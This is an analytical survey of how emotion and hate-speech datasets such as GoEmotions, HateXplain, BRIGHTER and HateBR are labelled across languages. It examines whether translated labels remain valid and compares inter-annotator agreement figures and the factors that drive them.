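GoEmotions and HateXplain contain only English posts, a limitation that Mathew and colleagues acknowledge for HateXplain. Researchers who need the same labels in another language can translate the posts and keep the English labels, or ask people who speak the language to label posts from scratch. Translation is far cheaper, but it works only if speakers of the other language would have labelled the translated posts the same way.

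### Translated versions

Volunteers have put several translations of GoEmotions on Hugging Face. The Lithuanian version, *lt_go_emotions* by SkyWater21, comes from Google Translate, and the Danish one, *go-emotion-dk-autotranlated-10k* by RJuro, is also a machine translation. Two are in Russian. Djacon's *ru_goemotions* has 34,000 comments and reduces the emotions to eight plus neutral, though two of the eight, interest and guilt, aren't GoEmotions labels. The other, *ru_go_emotions* by seara, has more than 100,000 rows. The smaller version of GoEmotions has only 54,263 comments, so this translation probably includes the individual votes, which the annotators based on the original English comments.

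In *Portuguese Translation*, antoniomenezes offered a Portuguese version to the maintainers of the GoEmotions page on Hugging Face. The maintainers suggested publishing it separately because their copy matches Google's English-only release.

None of these versions seems to include new votes or a published check of the labels by native speakers. The labels are apparently copied from the English datasets, so a high score shows only that a classifier can reproduce judgements about the English originals.

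*Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content* (2021) tried to measure how often Google Translate changes the emotion of a tweet. The researchers translated Arabic and Spanish tweets into English, and English tweets into other languages and back. A classifier trained on 23,000 English tweets labelled the results. If its label differed from the human label of the original, they counted a "mistranslation of emotion". But the classifier would also mislabel some untranslated tweets, so only the extra errors after translation can be attributed to Google Translate.

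Researchers can use translation with a classifier in two ways. They can translate the training data into the new language, as Petkevičius and Vitkutė-Adžgauskienė (2023) did in *Fine-tuning language models for emotion recognition in Lithuanian texts*, or translate each new text into English and give it to an English classifier. *MASIVE* (2024), a study of English and Spanish that uses GoEmotions as one of its tests, predicted that neither method would match training on text written by native speakers, although earlier work had been more encouraging.

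Researchers seem to have copied HateXplain's approach more than they translated its posts. For *X-MuTeST*, annotators highlighted words in Hindi, Telugu and English posts. *X-MuTeST* recommends testing models on its English posts together with HateXplain. Raquib, Mazumder and colleagues collected 19,203 Bangla YouTube comments for *BanHADEX*, with hate labels and human explanations. In both datasets, people judged posts in their original language.

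### Why votes don't translate

A vote records how one reader understood one text. Demszky and colleagues asked Indian speakers of English which emotions the writer of an English comment had expressed. Suppose two of them chose annoyance and the third chose anger. Three Brazilian readers of a Portuguese translation might all choose anger if the translator picked a stronger swear word, or disapproval if the translator picked a milder one. In both cases the English share of 0.67 for annoyance would be wrong for the translation, and finding the right share would require asking people who read Portuguese.

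The names of the emotions are also hard to translate. *EVOKE* (2026), a dataset of emotion words in Korean and English, notes that "dismay" has no exact Korean translation and that "sad" can correspond to several Korean words. Even if every comment were translated perfectly, Korean annotators would therefore be choosing between categories with different boundaries from the English ones.

Translation probably preserves majority labels better than it preserves split votes, which matter most to researchers who study disagreement. A comment that thanks someone is likely to express gratitude in any language, but changing one word can move a borderline comment from annoyance to anger.

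HateXplain would be even harder to translate. A slur may have no equally strong equivalent, and a translator who softens it could turn a hateful post into an offensive one. The highlights also mark particular English words, whose number and order change in translation.

A safer procedure is to translate first and collect the labels afterwards. *CULEMO* (2025) took questions about how people feel in certain situations and translated them into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish. Native speakers checked the translations and corrected, for example, references to gender and time in Amharic. Annotation began after these corrections, so the answers reflect what people read in their own language.

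### BRIGHTER's 28 languages

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, mostly avoided translation. They collected nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages from social media, news, speeches and literature, and had fluent speakers label them. The number of annotators per text varies widely:

| Annotators per text | Languages |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tatar |
| 3 | Afrikaans, Emakhuwa, Igbo, Indonesian, isiXhosa, isiZulu, Javanese, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Mozambican Portuguese, Nigerian Pidgin, Sundanese, Swahili, Swedish, Yoruba |
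| 4 or 5 | Hindi, Marathi |
| 5 | Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, Hausa, Latin American Spanish, Ukrainian |
| 7 | German |
| Varies | Romanian (3–8), Russian (3–10), Algerian Arabic (4–9), English (5–30) |

Annotators rated anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The final label includes an emotion if at least two annotators rated it 1 or more and the average rating is above 0.5. With three annotators, the second condition makes no difference, since even ratings of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67. With five annotators, ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.4, so the emotion is left out, but ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.6, so it is included even though three of the five annotators rated it absent.

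*Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025), which covers Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, requires three votes out of five, so it would have decided that last case differently. Muhammad and colleagues also published BRIGHTER's individual ratings, so anyone who prefers the stricter rule can apply it to that dataset.

Muhammad and colleagues checked the ratings using the split-half class match percentage. They divided each text's annotators at random into two groups, calculated a rating from each group, and counted how often the two ratings fell into the same class. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The scores were generally above 60%, which they regard as high.

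That is easy to reach, because the measure doesn't correct for chance. Suppose the groups' ratings for an emotion are 0 on 80% of texts, 1 on 10%, 2 on 6% and 3 on 4%. Two groups that assigned ratings at random at these rates would match 66% of the time (0.80² + 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.04²). The score also tends to rise with the number of annotators, as Muhammad and colleagues point out, so English, with up to 30 per text, has an advantage over Swahili, with three.

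*Beyond Majority Voting* reports Cohen's kappa values from 0.20 for Swahili to 0.63 for Kinyarwanda across ten of BRIGHTER's African languages. Evidently, agreement can be quite weak even when a reliability score is above 60%.

BRIGHTER's Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of its Mozambican Portuguese ones, so Muhammad and colleagues give both languages the same reliability score. They also seem to have reused the Portuguese ratings for the Emakhuwa texts, although they criticize an earlier dataset for relying on translations that may miss cultural nuances.

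### GoEmotions beside African datasets

*Beyond Majority Voting* also includes GoEmotions in a benchmark of 40 datasets in 18 languages. The GoEmotions comments stay in English, while 38 of the other 39 datasets consist of texts in languages used in Africa and their annotators' votes. The hate speech posts come from AfriHate, whose annotators chose between hate, abuse and neutral, which are similar to HateXplain's three classes. Three or four people labelled each post, and each annotator has a number in the data. In five of the languages, a two-to-two tie between hate and another label was resolved as hate.

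Eight African languages have datasets for all three of the benchmark's tasks:

| Language | Kappa, sentiment | Kappa, emotion | Kappa, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Igbo | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Yoruba | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Hausa | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Oromo | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
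| Tigrinya | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Kinyarwanda has the highest kappa for emotion and hate speech but the second lowest for sentiment, while Tigrinya has the highest for sentiment and the lowest for hate speech. Because the order of the languages isn't similar in every column, agreement probably depends more on each dataset's annotators, texts and instructions than on the language. Across all the AfriHate languages in the benchmark, the lowest kappa for hate speech is 0.36, for Somali.

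The benchmark was designed to test a method that needs less computation than giving each annotator a separate model. The method measures how often each pair of annotators agrees, sorts the annotators into a few groups (usually three) whose members tend to agree, and trains on each group's majority label. On GoEmotions, with Ekman's six emotions, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.604, compared with the 0.460 that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had published for BERT. The new models were built on XLM-RoBERTa, so the grouping may account for little of the gain.

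Some of the African baselines look like failed training runs. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of texts are neutral. A classifier that labeled every text neutral would have an F1 of 0.795 for that class and 0 for the other two, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.265. The published score for training on majority labels is also 0.265. The baseline for Nigerian Pidgin, 0.235, is close to what a classifier would get by labeling every text negative. Beating such baselines is weak evidence that the method works.

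### The 0.75 for Brazilian comments

Muscato and colleagues compared HateXplain with HateBRXplain, which Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto released in 2025, by training the same kinds of model on both. HateBRXplain consists of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, labelled offensive or not offensive, with words highlighted as reasons for the labels. Muscato and colleagues report that two experts annotated it and that their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

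However, the labels come from an older dataset, and *HateBR* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) describes them differently. Three specialists labeled every comment. The 0.75 is the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of them, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.74. Perhaps the two experts were the people who later added the highlights. The discrepancy hardly affects the number, because Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are almost equal when there are thousands of votes and none are missing.

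The score of 0.75 in Portuguese measures agreement on whether a comment is offensive, and an insult aimed at one politician counts as offensive. The gap between it and the 0.46 in English therefore doesn't show that Brazilians agree more about hate speech. Vargas and colleagues labelled hate speech in a separate step, for which they report no agreement score. They found it in 727 comments, and 496 of those attacked people for their political party, which wasn't among the groups that HateXplain's annotators could choose.

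The two projects also differed in most other ways that affect agreement:

| | HateXplain | HateBR |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Hateful, offensive, normal | Offensive, not offensive |
| Annotators | 253 crowd workers, three per post | The same three specialists throughout |
| Posts | Found with lists of hateful and offensive words | Comments on six politicians' accounts |
| Guidance | Definitions and examples | Any pejorative expression makes a comment offensive |

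The effect of the number of classes can be estimated by merging HateXplain's hateful and offensive votes. In the test set, annotators were divided over whether a post was normal on 545 of 1,924 posts, or 28%. If the rate was the same elsewhere, and with the 919 posts that received three different votes added, they were divided on about 32% of all posts. Two of the three pairs of votes disagree on each of these, so observed disagreement is 0.21. About 40% of votes were for normal, so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.48, and

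α = 1 − 0.21 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

Having two classes instead of three thus accounts for about a third of the gap. The Brazilian specialists also agreed less on finer distinctions. When they sorted the offensive comments into slightly, moderately and highly offensive, their average kappa was 0.47 and their Fleiss' kappa 0.46. This shows how much agreement can change when the same people answer a different question. The match with HateXplain's 0.46 is a coincidence, since this step left out the inoffensive comments.

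Expertise and guidelines probably explain much of the rest. The Brazilian annotators had doctorates or were working towards them, and the specialists on the project devised the labelling scheme themselves. Their rules also came close to counting words, since one pejorative expression made a comment offensive, two made it moderately offensive, and three in sequence made it highly offensive. When Röttger and colleagues gave annotators detailed criteria, the rules alone had a larger effect than the whole gap between the datasets.

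The choice of posts also mattered. HateXplain's normal posts had all matched a list of hateful or offensive words, so annotators had to decide what the listed word meant in context. Under the Brazilian rules, an inoffensive comment contained no pejorative expression. One example was a question to a politician about who had told her something.

Vargas and colleagues also removed surplus comments until exactly half were offensive, which tends to raise kappa. Two specialists who each labelled 93% of comments correctly would have a kappa of 0.74 on an even split, but 0.51 if one comment in ten were offensive. AfriHate's annotators were unanimous on 75% of Twi posts and 61% of isiXhosa posts, yet kappa is lower for Twi (0.48 against 0.55) because 84% of Twi posts are abuse, which makes chance agreement high. The even split doesn't help explain the gap with HateXplain, whose merged classes are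 also fairly balanced, but it means that the kappa of 0.75 wouldn't apply to Brazilian comments in general.

Finally, the English score can't be attributed to any one country, because Mathew and colleagues didn't publish where their annotators lived. The Brazilian score comes from three highly educated women.

### A fairer comparison

Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, in *Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, used data that come closer to a fair comparison. The annotation process was the same in English, Italian and Slovenian. Two people labelled each post as appropriate, inappropriate, offensive or violent, and the dataset keeps both votes. Agreement was almost identical:

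| Language | Platform | Same label | Krippendorff's alpha (ordered classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | YouTube | 83% | 0.58 |
| Italian | YouTube | 82% | 0.57 |
| Slovenian | Twitter | 79% | 0.57 |

These alphas are weighted by how far apart the classes are, so they shouldn't be compared with HateXplain's 0.46. Comparing them with each other is also imperfect, since the Slovenian posts come from another platform. Still, the gap between them is much smaller than the one between the Portuguese and English figures. The alphas for the five countries in *Multi3Hate* are also fairly close to one another.

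Grigor and colleagues used the votes to test whether disagreement helps in training. A multilingual model trained on both votes for every post had an average weighted F1 of 0.808, against 0.812 for one trained only on posts where the annotators agreed. Weighted F1 mostly reflects the common classes, but on violent posts the model trained on all votes did better in every language, with F1 scores of 0.28 against 0.27 in English, 0.45 against 0.39 in Italian and 0.25 against 0.16 in Slovenian. It was also trained on more data and for longer, so the votes on disputed posts may not account for all of the improvement.

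Öhman and colleagues decline to compare the overall amount of disagreement in GoEmotions and BRIGHTER, because agreement depends on the question, the form of the answers, the annotators and the statistic. Comparing Brazil with the United States, for example, would require keeping all four the same. Researchers would recruit ordinary readers in both countries in the same way and give them the same classes, with guidelines that native speakers of each language had checked. Each post would need the same number of votes, and the two samples would need similar shares of hateful and offensive posts.

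The posts are the hardest part to match. Translated posts have the same content but may sound odd or lose their force, while local posts sound natural but may be easier to judge in one country than in the other. Using some of each would show whether the result depends on which kind is used. Researchers should also recruit several separate panels in each country, because a difference between Brazil and the United States means little if two Brazilian panels differ by just as much.

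A smaller experiment could help explain why agreement was 0.75 on the Brazilian dataset and 0.46 on HateXplain. Specialists and crowd workers who read both languages would label samples from both datasets. Each group would use the Brazilian guidelines for some posts and HateXplain's for others. If agreement rose with the Brazilian guidelines in both languages, the guidelines would be the main cause of the gap. If agreement stayed higher on the Portuguese comments under both sets of guidelines, those comments would be easier to judge.
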